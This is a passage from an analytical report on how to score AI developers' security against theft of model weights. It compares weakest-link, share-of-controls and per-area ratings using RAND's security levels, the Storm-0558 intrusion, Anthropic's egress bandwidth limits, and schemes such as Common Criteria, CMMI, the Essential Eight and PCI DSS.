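The chain analogy therefore fits the system as a whole, which is about as strong as its weakest route. The layer analogy fits each route, whose strength comes from its layers in combination. Many equally weak routes add up to more risk than any one of them, as the earlier example with ten routes showed. If the layers on a route fail independently, the chance that a thief gets through is the product of their failure rates. A failure that layers share goes into the calculation separately.

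Reliability engineers use minimal cut sets to identify the combinations of failures that bring a system down. In weight security, a cut set is a group of controls whose absence leaves some route open from end to end. It is minimal if restoring any one of them closes the route. A control is a single point of failure when it forms a minimal cut set on its own.

Here is a simplified map of one developer's routes, assuming that any control in place holds.

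| Route to the weights | Controls that close it |
|---|---|
| A hacker logs in with a stolen password | Multifactor authentication, copy-resistant interface, output limit |
| A bribed researcher uses normal access | Copy-resistant interface, output limit |
| A burglar carries off the disks | Locked data centre, encryption |
| A hacker finds a stray copy on a research server | Tracking of copies |

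There are three minimal cut sets: the interface with the output limit, the locks with the encryption, and copy tracking by itself. The password route doesn't add a fourth, because if the interface and the output limit are both missing, the bribed researcher can take the weights whether or not the company uses multifactor authentication.

On this map, a developer could lack both multifactor authentication and locks on its data centre without leaving any route open, while a developer that lacked only the tracking of copies would have an open route. The weakest-link rule ranks the second developer higher, because multifactor authentication is an SL1 control and tracking is an SL2 control. Scoring by the share of controls met also ranks the second developer higher, because it has one gap rather than two.

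Whether a control is a single point of failure also depends on which other controls are missing. If the developer has no copy-resistant interface, the output limit is all that stops a bribed researcher. The absence of a control can therefore go from harmless to decisive because of a gap elsewhere, and no fixed weight can reflect this.

This method can make a control look unimportant if the map leaves out a route to the weights. For example, multifactor authentication appears in none of the three minimal cut sets, but it would be a single point of failure if the assessor had forgotten a maintenance account that can read the weights directly and that only multifactor authentication protects. An assessor therefore has to know every route to prove that a gap is harmless, although one open route is enough to prove that a gap is decisive.

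### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

In *k-Zero Day Safety* (2013), Wang, Jajodia and colleagues measure a network's security by k, the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach a given target. They count flaws instead of estimating probabilities because they assume that nobody can measure how likely an unknown flaw is. A higher k means a safer network, because an attacker is less likely to have several suitable flaws at the same time.

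Their example has an attacker outside a small network with two computers. Computer 1 runs a web server, computer 2 holds the target, and both run the same remote login program. A firewall blocks outside connections to computer 2. The attacker has three options:

- break into computer 1 through the web server, then into computer 2 through the login program (two flaws)
- break into both computers through the login program (one flaw, used twice)
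- get past the firewall, then break into computer 2 through the login program (two flaws)

The attacker's easiest option needs one flaw, so k is 1. If the administrator lets only approved addresses use the login program on computer 1, the attacker needs a second flaw to get round this, and k rises to 2. A scanner that checks only for known flaws would rate the network as secure both before and after the change.

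The metric combines the two scales by adding up the flaws along each route and taking the minimum over all routes. It also accounts for one kind of shared failure by counting a flaw that opens two computers only once. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier metric that averages the lengths of all attack paths. Adding a long, difficult route would raise that average, even though every existing route would be as easy as before.

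In these terms, RAND's two, four and eight layers resemble requiring k to be at least 2, 4 and 8, as long as no single flaw defeats two layers. The match isn't exact, because k counts zero-days and a bribe is not one. However, the model can start from an attacker who already has an insider's access, so an assessor could calculate k separately for outsiders and employees. The count also treats a $10,000 flaw the same as a $2.5 million one.

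Calculating k exactly is impractical for large networks. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues note in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the problem is computationally intractable and that the original method assumes a complete map of possible attacks. An assessor can still get an upper limit on k from any route they find. If one route needs only two flaws, k is at most 2.

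### Storm-0558: several gaps on one route

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft, which ran the email service.

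The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, which are digital passes showing that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens. As of the Board's report, Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The stolen key alone shouldn't have been enough. The table lists four gaps that the Board describes, each with the likely result if Microsoft had closed only that gap.

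| Gap | Likely result of closing it |
|---|---|
| The group obtained the key | No forged tokens |
| Microsoft delayed the key's retirement, planned for March 2021 | The key no longer works in 2023 |
| Business email accepted tokens signed with a consumer key | The group gets into consumer accounts only |
| Microsoft didn't detect the theft of the key | Microsoft may replace the key before the group uses it |

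None of these gaps was decisive by itself. An old key does no harm if nobody has stolen it, and a system that would accept the wrong kind of key does no harm if nobody has one to misuse. For business email, the first three gaps formed a cut set, meaning that together they were enough to allow a breach.

Suppose an assessor had examined Microsoft early in 2023 and found the overdue key and the faulty check. Two gaps would hardly have affected a score based on the share of controls met. The weakest-link rule would have lowered the rating, but it would have done the same for two gaps on unrelated routes. The useful finding would have been that only the secrecy of one key still protected business email accounts around the world, and the assessor could have reached it without knowing about the theft.

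The gaps probably weren't independent either. The Board found that Microsoft's corporate culture gave too little priority to security investment and risk management, and that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked. A culture like that can weaken every layer a company runs, so it is a plausible real example of the 5% shared failure.

The layer that finally worked belonged to a Microsoft customer, the US State Department. On 15 June 2023, the department's security team noticed unusual access to its email, and the next day a rule the team had written set off several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

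The group's campaign had begun in May, at least two weeks before the alarm. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. With no limit on output, an alarm that slow would come too late to stop a theft of weights, since a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. Under RAND's SL4 output limit, a thief would get about 0.6% of the weights in six weeks, and RAND doubts that even 1% would be of much use.

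## Developers that meet higher-level controls and miss lower-level ones

A developer could install an output limit strict enough to meet an SL4 control but miss an SL1 control because some of its staff still log in with only a password. A single level describes such an uneven profile badly, because a high level implies that the developer has already met the easier controls.

Social scientists call a list with this property a cumulative scale, or a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who described it in 1944. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are taller than 150, 165 and 180 centimetres. Anyone with two yeses must have said yes to the first two questions and no to the third, so the total shows how they answered each question. If the survey instead asks whether people own a car, a dog and a piano, a total of two could come from any of three combinations of answers.

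If each of RAND's five levels is either complete or incomplete, there are 32 possible combinations. Only six have no incomplete level below a complete one, and a single rating can fully describe only those six. The weakest-link rule gives each of the other 26 one of the same six ratings by ignoring everything above the first incomplete level.

Some of RAND's controls do form true scales. The password rules start at about eight characters in SL1 and rise to 60 bits of entropy (a measure of how hard a password is to guess) in SL2 and 128 bits in SL4. A developer that meets the SL4 rule has in effect met the SL1 rule. Another example is "zero trust", an approach that doesn't trust users or devices just because they are inside the company network. A US government model divides it into four stages, and RAND requires one more stage at each level from SL1 to SL4.

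Developers don't have to adopt controls that do different jobs in order of security level. RAND mostly assigned controls to levels based on the attacker they are meant to stop, not on how hard they are to implement. A company may well find it easier to ban phones near the weights, as SL4 requires, than to track every network device, as SL2 requires.

Guttman also proposed measuring how well real answers fit a scale by the share of answers that the totals reproduce correctly. He applied this measure to groups of people, and researchers usually accept 90% or more, but it also works roughly for one developer. Developer A, from the earlier comparison, fits perfectly, since its only gap up to SL3 is at SL3 and it meets no SL4 controls. Developer B meets 87 controls, which on a perfect scale would be all 80 up to SL3 and seven from SL4. It actually meets 77 up to SL3 and ten from SL4, so it lacks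 three controls that its total would predict and has three that it wouldn't. Six of its 100 answers are therefore out of place, and the fit is 94%. That is above the usual 90%, but the measure counts all errors equally, and any of the three gaps could be an open route to the weights.

### Why developers build out of order

RAND generally recommends that organisations put mature versions of one level's controls in place before spending on the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. It makes an exception for organisations that have to move up several levels within a few years. They may need to identify the advanced measures that take longest and start on them while still working on the lower levels.

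Thiergart and colleagues built their draft SL5 standard around that exception. Their task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to build a shielded building or redesign a chip, so the first draft concentrates on facilities, hardware and slow organisational changes. For example, it calls for entrance vestibules that stop one person from following another through the door, and for AI chips that can keep data hidden from the computer they are plugged into. Chip makers need years to add such features, and customers can influence a chip's design only before it is final.

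The draft also warns that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards. A developer that followed only the draft could therefore have a building that meets SL5 but still have gaps in its SL1 controls. Under the weakest-link rule, that developer would receive no level. This result would fairly describe its security on the day of the assessment but would be a poor guide to how soon it could reach SL5.

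Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report on model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now, even if nobody deploys all of them straight away. One proposal is to build small prototype data centres that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turns out after training to need strong protection.

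An undeployed tool protects nothing, so an assessor should mark the control as unmet. But a developer with a finished, empty SL5 facility is in a much better position than one with only a plan for a facility, and a list of met and unmet controls doesn't show that. The assessor could add a column for how long the developer would need to put each unmet control into operation.

Prototype facilities also make a developer's security uneven across locations. RAND considers five environments where a developer has to protect its models: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations run by another organisation. A developer might have SL4 controls around the servers that handle customer requests and SL2 controls around its research cluster. If both hold copies of the same model, a thief can target the research cluster. The difference may be a sensible way to save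 money if the research cluster holds only older models.

A developer may also deliberately protect different assets to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The reverse would make less sense because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, so a company that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights to a suitable level. An assessor who put both sets of controls on one list would find the example company's security uneven, even though it had met its own targets.

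### Whether the higher control makes up for the gap

A higher-level control can replace the missing lower-level one, depend on it, or guard a different route. An assessor can tell which by asking whether any attack the missing control would have stopped can still succeed, and whether the higher-level control still works without the lower-level one. The table applies both questions to three pairs of controls from RAND's lists.

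| Higher control in place | Lower control missing | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| No usable USB ports on the servers that hold the weights (SL4) | Training staff never to plug in untrusted devices (SL2) | Replaces it, on those servers |
| Two people must approve changes to sensitive code (SL3) | No sharing of accounts (SL1) | Depends on it |
| Computing time that doesn't vary with the weights (SL5) | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops (SL2) | Guards a different route |

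RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. At SL2, the developer trains employees about such cables. At SL4, the developer removes the ports from machines in the protected area or fills them with epoxy, which blocks the cables on those machines even if employees haven't had the SL2 training.

Staff laptops still have working USB ports, however, and hacking one may bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND's SL3 list suggests software that disables USB ports for unapproved devices, which would help, although a malicious cable might identify itself as an approved keyboard. The SL2 training also covers phishing and password handling, which epoxy doesn't address. The assessor can therefore excuse only the part of the training about USB devices, and only for machines with epoxied ports.

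The two-person rule fails in a different way when engineers share their passwords. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one engineer's account. If the two approvers' accounts are independent, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting both. If the approvers share passwords, taking over one account may be enough to get the other, and the chance could go back up to 10%. An engineer who wanted to steal the weights could also approve their own change from a colleague's account.

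The developer in this example has implemented the SL3 control but gets almost no security benefit from it. An aggregate score based on the share of controls met would still give the control a full point, so it would overstate the developer's security by more than the missing SL1 control alone would suggest. The assessor should withhold credit for the two-person rule until the developer stops the sharing. RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass the rule. At SL4 it adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight.

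The SL5 control in the last pair prevents timing attacks, in which an attacker learns about the weights by measuring how long the model takes to compute its answers. It still works if a researcher also keeps the weights on a laptop, but it does nothing to stop someone from stealing the laptop. The assessor should give the developer full credit for the SL5 control and treat the SL2 gap as if that control didn't exist.

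The usual scoring rules treat these cases the same. Each pair has one met control and one unmet one, so each adds the same amount to an unweighted count. If the developers meet every other control up to the higher level, the weakest-link rule gives SL1 to both the one without USB training and the one with weights on a laptop. The missing training may weaken the first developer's security only slightly, while a thief could get the second developer's model by stealing the laptop.

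A higher-level control can also replace a lower-level one that does a different job, by stopping the thief later on the same route. For example, an output limit may stop a thief who got in because multifactor authentication was missing. One developer has publicly begun to build such a limit.

### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's own standard, and its numbering doesn't match RAND's. The security half of the standard required protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, including organised criminals, but not against states that target the company specifically. Anthropic added more than 100 controls and said that most of those described in the paper were established good practice.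 The one it singled out as more experimental was "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic's limits on the rate of outbound data weren't yet as tight as the company wanted. It wrote in its announcement that it expected the permitted rates to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights out before anyone noticed. To set up the limits, the company had already had to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It also described the limits as preparation for isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

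Output limits first appear in RAND's lists at SL3, but only as one of several ways to make an interface to the weights harder to abuse. SL4 requires them on every network connection out of the protected area, enforced by hardware such as cables with limited capacity. The limit Anthropic describes, like the SL4 control, is meant to hold up even after an attacker has compromised other systems. But Anthropic's description omits the size of the limit and whether hardware enforces it, so an assessor couldn't mark the SL4 control as met from that description alone.

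Other parts of the programme resemble SL4. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. RAND has a stricter version at SL4, where every approved program first needs a thorough security review.

However, the ASL-3 standard left out part of SL3's purpose, which includes stopping an employee who has access to the weights. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard's scope and defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A revision that took effect on 14 May 2025 had widened this exclusion (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier wording explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

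Anthropic was therefore working on an SL4 type of control while its standard covered only part of the SL3 goal. This doesn't prove that it lacked any particular SL3 control. Anyone who wanted access to the weights also had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Those measures make theft harder for insiders whether or not the standard includes them. But Anthropic said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. If one of those exceptions applied to the approval rule, the rule would have the same weakness as the one with shared accounts.

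A loose bandwidth limit depends on lower-level logging and monitoring to catch a theft before the thief has taken enough. Suppose a thief needs 100 gigabytes, a tenth of a one-terabyte model. If the security team always notices a theft within a day, a limit of about 9 megabits per second keeps the thief from getting that much. If the team takes six weeks, as long as Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes, the limit has to be about 0.2 megabits per second. RAND requires a log of access to the weights from SL1 and automatic detection of unusual activity from SL3. Its SL4 bandwidth limit is so low that a thief could not take enough in a year, even unnoticed, so for theft over the network the limit largely replaces logging and monitoring.

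An assessor shouldn't assume that the 2025 description is still accurate. Anthropic completely rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's list of policy changes, which runs to May 2026, doesn't mention the bandwidth limits. The company also removed some passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. That is a reasonable precaution, since a thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. A careful outside assessor would record the control as "introduced by May 2025, strength not established" and leave it out of any count of SL4 controls met.

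### Reporting an uneven profile

Standards bodies in other fields have had to describe uneven profiles for decades and have found several ways to do it without reducing them to one number.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. They measure how thoroughly an evaluator has examined a product, not how secure it is. A product that meets every requirement of one level and some from higher levels gets the lower level marked "augmented", usually written as a plus sign. Makers of smart-card chips, for example, often get EAL5+ by adding the most demanding grade of vulnerability testing to the EAL5 package.

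The standard lets a vendor add requirements to a level but not remove them, so a vendor can't claim "EAL5 minus one requirement". Under the same rule, B would be "SL1 augmented", with a list of 67 extra controls. "SL3 minus three controls, plus ten from SL4" would be much shorter and would tell readers exactly what is missing, but many of them would remember only the "SL3". The Common Criteria rule ensures that a product meets every requirement of its headline level.

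This method's weakness is that the plus sign doesn't show how many controls a developer has added. Developer A would be "SL2 augmented" with 29 extra controls, and a developer with one extra control would get the same plus. Readers have to look up the list of additions, then work out what B lacks, because the list contains only what B has added. The Common Criteria does handle dependence between requirements better than most schemes. Many of its requirements name others that they rely on, and a vendor that adds one must include those too or justify leaving them out. Under the same rule, an AI developer that claimed credit for two-person approval would have to show that its staff don't share accounts.

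RAND cites IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, as one of the more prescriptive frameworks. It allows a separate level for each of seven areas, including identifying users, keeping data confidential, restricting data flow and responding to events in time. These levels, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. An operator can set a different vector for each zone of a plant, which would suit a developer that protects its research cluster and its customer-facing servers differently.

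To apply this to B, suppose that its 100 controls fall into four areas, each with five SL4 controls. B's SL2 gap is in access, and both of its SL3 gaps are in staff. The ten SL4 controls it meets are the five in network security and the five in physical security.

| Area | Every control met up to | Highest level with any control met |
|---|---|---|
| Access | SL1 | SL3 |
| Network | SL4 | SL4 |
| Physical | SL4 | SL4 |
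| Staff | SL2 | SL3 |

B's vector, the middle column, is 1, 4, 4, 2. It shows that B has strong building and network security but a problem with access, which a reader couldn't learn from "SL1" or "87%". But the 1 for access would be the same if B had missed every access control above SL1. The vector also scores each area separately, although a single route may cross several areas. A thief with a stolen password might get past the access controls and still be stopped by the network's output limit, and the vector doesn't show whether the limit is on that route.

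IEC 62443 also distinguishes the level an operator is aiming for, the level its equipment could provide if properly configured, and the level it has achieved. The developer with the empty SL5 facility could then report SL5 as the building's capability and a much lower level as achieved, and nobody would have to decide whether to count the building.

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which companies use to assess how well they manage work such as software development, offers both a single overall rating and a set of separate ones. The "staged" representation gives the whole organisation a maturity level from 1 to 5. To reach a level, the organisation has to satisfy every process area (a group of related practices) at that level and those below. The "continuous" representation grades each process area separately, and CMMI has a rule for converting these grades into an overall level.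 Later versions dropped the two names but kept both kinds of rating.

B is SL1 in staged form. In continuous form, it has the same four levels as in the vector, and taking the lowest converts them to SL1 again. With both forms, readers can check one against the other, and managers can see that closing the access gap would raise the overall rating to SL2. The continuous form is easier to abuse when used alone, because a company can choose which areas to have assessed. B could commission an assessment of only its network and physical security and truthfully advertise SL4 in both.

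CMMI's guidance discourages organisations from skipping levels because advanced processes without a foundation tend to fail under stress. This reasoning applies well to controls that depend on lower-level ones, such as two-person approval, but poorly to controls such as epoxy in USB ports, which depend on them much less.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey of how companies secure the software they write, takes nearly the opposite approach. It groups activities into 12 practices and assigns each activity to one of three levels based on how common it is among the surveyed companies, with the most common at level 1. Its charts show a company's "high-water mark" in each practice, which is the highest level at which the assessors saw any activity. A company that does one level 3 activity in a practice and none from levels 1 and 2 gets a 3 for that practice.

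This is the highest-control rule, applied to one practice at a time. It gives B the scores in the right-hand column (3, 4, 4 and 3), which don't show the access gap. BSIMM presents the chart as a rough picture for comparing companies, and also records which individual activities each company carries out. The chart is useful for seeing where a company has started work, but it would be dangerous as a rating of weight security, because B could miss every access control but one and still score 3.

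Comparing the two columns shows whether a developer has met controls out of order. If the highest level with any control met is only one above the last complete level, the developer is partway through its next level and has met nothing out of order. If the difference is two or more, it has met at least one control above a level it hasn't finished. Developer B's difference is two in access, one in staff and zero elsewhere. Over the whole list, the difference is three for Developer B and one for Developer A. The test is exact, but the size of the difference doesn't measure danger, since one missing visitor log can make it large.

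Gaps that leave B with the same levels can differ in how dangerous they are, so readers need to know which control is missing and how it relates to the ones in place. Suppose B's access gap is that some staff share accounts. The report should then warn that any two-person approval among B's SL3 controls may be worthless. If the gap is instead that B encrypts some copies of the weights with SL1's 128-bit keys rather than the 256-bit keys that SL2 requires, a thief is unlikely to get in by breaking the encryption, and the entry can be a single line.

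## What security schemes outside AI show about each rule

Buyers of encryption products have used a weakest-link rating for decades. NIST's FIPS 140-3 standard applies to cryptographic modules, the chips, devices or software that encrypt data and hold the keys. A laboratory rates a module from Level 1 to Level 4 in up to 11 areas, such as physical security and user authentication. The overall rating is the lowest area rating, so a module with Level 3 in ten areas and Level 2 in one is rated Level 2 overall. Areas that don't apply, such as physical security for software, don't count. The certificate shows where an area rating differs from the overall one, and NIST has advised buyers that a single area may matter more to them than the overall level.

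The minimum covers only what is inside the certified module's boundary. Around the start of 2010, the German security firm SySS showed that it could unlock encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had Level 2 certificates under the previous version of the standard. Software on the user's PC checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking signal every time. NIST's initial analysis traced the fault to that software, which was outside the certified module. Similarly, a rating of the servers that hold an AI developer's weights could miss a gap if it left out the laptops administrators use to manage them.

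### The Essential Eight

Australia applies a weakest-link rule to whole organisations and publishes results that show how the rule works in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cyber defence agency, chose eight groups of controls, or "strategies", called the Essential Eight. Each strategy has maturity levels from 0 to 3, which correspond to increasingly capable attackers, as RAND's levels do.

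ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) applies the weakest-link rule twice. An organisation can't claim a maturity level for a mitigation strategy if one of its controls is ineffective, and it can't claim that level overall if one strategy falls below it. Assessors can also record "no visibility" when they couldn't examine a control properly. This blocks the level just as an ineffective control does, but readers can tell the two apart. NIST's "other than satisfied" finding doesn't distinguish them.

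Organisations are also supposed to reach the same level in all eight strategies before moving higher. An earlier revision of the Essential Eight introduced this advice, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*. ASD tells organisations not to begin an assessment for Level 2 until an assessment has shown they meet Level 1.

Since July 2022, the federal government has required about 100 departments and agencies to reach Level 2. About 90 other government corporations and companies don't have to answer ASD's annual survey, but most do. The table, based on ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), gives the share of all responding entities at Level 2 or higher. The last row adds up the figures for the eight strategies to get the average number of strategies at that level per entity.

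| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Restricting Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Application control (only approved programs can run) | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restricting administrator privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multifactor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
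| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| **All eight (overall Level 2)** | **25%** | **15%** | **22%** |
| **Average number of strategies at Level 2** | **4.2** | **3.5** | **4.4** |

In the survey of Australian government security, the weakest-link figure was lower in 2025 than in 2023 while the average was higher, so whether security appears to have improved depends on which figure is used.

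The overall Level 2 figure mostly followed the figure for the hardest strategy, the one in which the fewest entities reached Level 2. This was administrator privileges in 2023 and multifactor authentication in the next two years. The overall figure cannot exceed the figure for that strategy, because an entity must reach Level 2 in all eight. Each year, a little under two-thirds of the entities that reached Level 2 in the hardest strategy had also reached it in the other seven (25 of every 40, 15 of every 23 and 22 of every 34).

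Entities that did well in one strategy also tended to do well in others. If success in each had been independent, fewer than 1% of entities would have reached Level 2 in all eight in any of these years. This makes the weakest-link rule less harsh than it looks, because well-run organisations tend to pass in every strategy.

The overall figure doesn't reflect progress among the other 78% of entities, which averaged 3.4 strategies at Level 2 in 2025, up from 2.7 for those that fell short in 2024.

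### New requirements and new habits

Most of the fall in 2024 probably came from harder requirements that ASD set for Level 2 in November 2023. Entities could previously meet the multifactor authentication requirement with weaker methods such as security questions, but now they needed a method that resists phishing, so an entity that changed nothing could drop below Level 2. ASD also moved the requirement to block programs on a Microsoft list from Level 3 to Level 2, and asked entities to choose what to back up based on how critical the data was to their business.

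ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) said only that the new requirements "may account for" the fall. A year later, ASD called them the primary reason that entities hadn't regained the 2023 level. It gave specific explanations for multifactor authentication, application control and backups, the three strategies still below their 2023 figures. Administrator privileges and application hardening also fell in 2024, by 9 and 11 points. The published figures don't show how much of those falls came from stricter rules and how much from worse practice.

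The increase in survey respondents, from about 164 entities in 2023 to 179 in 2024, explains little of the drop in the overall figure from 25% to 15%. If all the additional entities had failed, the figure would have dropped only to about 23%.

The recovery in 2025 is easier to interpret because ASD did not change the model that year. Results for all eight strategies rose by 8 to 15 points. The levels depend on entities' own answers, so entities had either improved their security or described it more generously. ASD's experts carried out only seven full assessments of high-priority entities that year.

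Anyone who rates AI developers will have the same problem when attackers improve and the list of controls has to change. Scoring the same evidence under both the old list and the new one would separate the effect of the new list from changes in a developer's security, though this would take some extra work in the year of the change.

### How much substitutes matter

The figures in the table count compensating controls, but ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023) also gives the results without them. In 2023, 25% of entities reached overall Level 2 when compensating controls were counted and 17% when they were not, up from 19% and 11% in 2022. Nearly a third of the entities that passed in 2023 therefore needed at least one compensating control. For administrator privileges, the 2023 figures were 40% with compensating controls and 28% without.

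A substitute has to give protection equivalent to the original control. In one of ASD's examples, an organisation can't patch a low-risk server. It plans to retire the server within two months, puts someone in charge of the risk and adds strong protections in the meantime, and the assessor lets it keep its level. In another, an organisation leaves multifactor authentication off a cloud service because turning it on would be inconvenient and users would complain. It fails because it accepts the risk without adding any other protection.

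Real cases can be harder to judge, and organisations have a reason to be optimistic about their own substitute controls. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* describes an audit of the department that runs Australia's Parliament House, which had suffered a serious cyber incident in 2019. Auditors found that the department was relying on compensating controls that didn't adequately cover all its systems. Its approach fell short in all seven of the strategies where it used risk mitigations.

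Queensland's state government went further than ASD, citing the model's "lack of flexibility". Its *Essential Eight guideline* (2024) lets an agency formally accept the risk of a missing control and mark the control "not applicable" if it can show the risk assessment. In the guideline's example, an agency patches 95% of its applications within 48 hours and its security chief accepts the risk of the remaining 5%. This avoids failing an agency over trivial gaps, but two agencies with the same rating can have different controls, depending on how much risk their managers were willing to accept.

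### When the average and the pass rate move apart

ASD also scans government systems from the internet, so some of its data isn't self-reported. For each protection, ASD gives the share of all domains or servers that have it, and the share of entities that have it on at least 90% of theirs. The second figure works like the pass mark in the earlier worked comparison.

| Protection | Share of domains or servers, 2022 to 2023 | Share of entities reaching 90%, 2022 to 2023 |
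|---|---|---|
| Email domain security | 62% to 59% | 33% to 39% |
| Email encryption | 34% to 39% | 20% to 18% |
| Website encryption | 29% to 37% | 4% to 10% |
| No dormant websites (for entities, none at all) | 80% to 83% | 40% to 33% |

For three of the four protections, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Some entities run far more domains and servers than others, so one large entity can raise or lower the overall share while barely changing the count of entities. The same could happen with an AI developer's systems. If a developer encrypts the weights on 1,000 servers but forgets ten, the share of servers with encrypted weights is 99%, but each of the ten may hold a complete copy.

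### Australia changes its scheme

In October 2026, ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight called the Essentials, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. It is keeping both frameworks available during the transition. The new framework gives each area of an organisation its own maturity rating, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), and iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* also says organisations will report by area. *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over* (Lisay, 2026) notes that old ratings won't convert to the new scoring. The series of results in the table above will therefore be hard to continue.

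The change is only weak evidence against weakest-link scoring. ASD's main stated reason was that a fixed list of technical controls suited cloud computing, AI and other new technology poorly. The new scheme also relies more on assessors. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that whether security works is a better question than whether an organisation ticked the box, but that few people are qualified to answer it.

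### Payment cards: mostly compliant, rarely perfect

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and they comply only if they meet every requirement that applies to them. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, has published the share that fully complied at an interim check and the size of the gaps at those that didn't.

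In 2016, 55% of companies were fully compliant, according to Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report*. Those that failed were missing 13% of the controls on average. Across all the companies, about 94% of controls were therefore in place, even though 45% of companies failed. Verizon's later reports put full compliance at 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. Swings that large are more likely with an all-or-nothing measure, because losing or fixing a single control can change whether a company passes.

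Verizon also wrote in 2017 that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Much of this apparent support for the weakest-link rule may come from how investigators establish compliance. For example, Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and announced a huge breach in January 2009. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant.

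Forensic investigators look much harder than routine assessors do, and they already know that something went wrong. The standard has well over 200 detailed requirements. If a company met each one on 99% of days, independently of the rest, it would be fully compliant on only 13% of days. At 98%, that falls to 2%. A successful breach also almost proves that the company failed some requirements, such as monitoring logs and fixing known flaws. A fairer test would send investigators to both breached companies and similar companies that hadn't been breached, without telling them which were which.

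Verizon's comparison of individual requirements is more useful. The breached companies did worse than others on 10 of the standard's 12 main requirements, which suggests that their security was weaker in general. A score based on the share of controls met would also have reflected that weakness.

### Which scores predict breaches

In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a review of the evidence, Woods and Böhme show that better security goes with fewer compromises once researchers account for how much a company has to lose and how often criminals attack it. Without those adjustments, companies with more security sometimes appear to suffer more breaches, because a large bank, for example, attracts more attacks than a bakery and also spends more on security. The link between better security and fewer compromises is clearest in studies that combine several indicators of security instead of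 relying on one.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu and colleagues (2015) trained a statistical model on more than 1,000 reported incidents and 258 signs that anyone can observe from outside an organisation, including misconfigured servers and malicious traffic from its network. The model correctly flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. That is a good result for an aggregate score, but it is less useful for judging a single company. If 1% of organisations have an incident in a given year, only about one in 12 of those flagged will have one. Another limitation is that the model was trained on incidents that became public.

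The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme uses an all-or-nothing rating. An organisation gets a certificate only if it meets requirements in all five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. Researchers at Lancaster University tested the five controls against 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, using small companies' networks as case studies. The controls fully or partly dealt with about 99% of the vulnerabilities. The researchers tested the controls working as intended, against the kind of attack the scheme was designed to stop.

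The British government also says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But the certificates weren't assigned at random, and organisations that apply for one probably already care more about security. They may also differ in size and industry from those that don't apply. The comparison also can't show which scoring rule works better, because it groups organisations that just missed a certificate with those that have no security at all. Testing the weakest-link rule would require knowing how often the organisations that just missed made claims.

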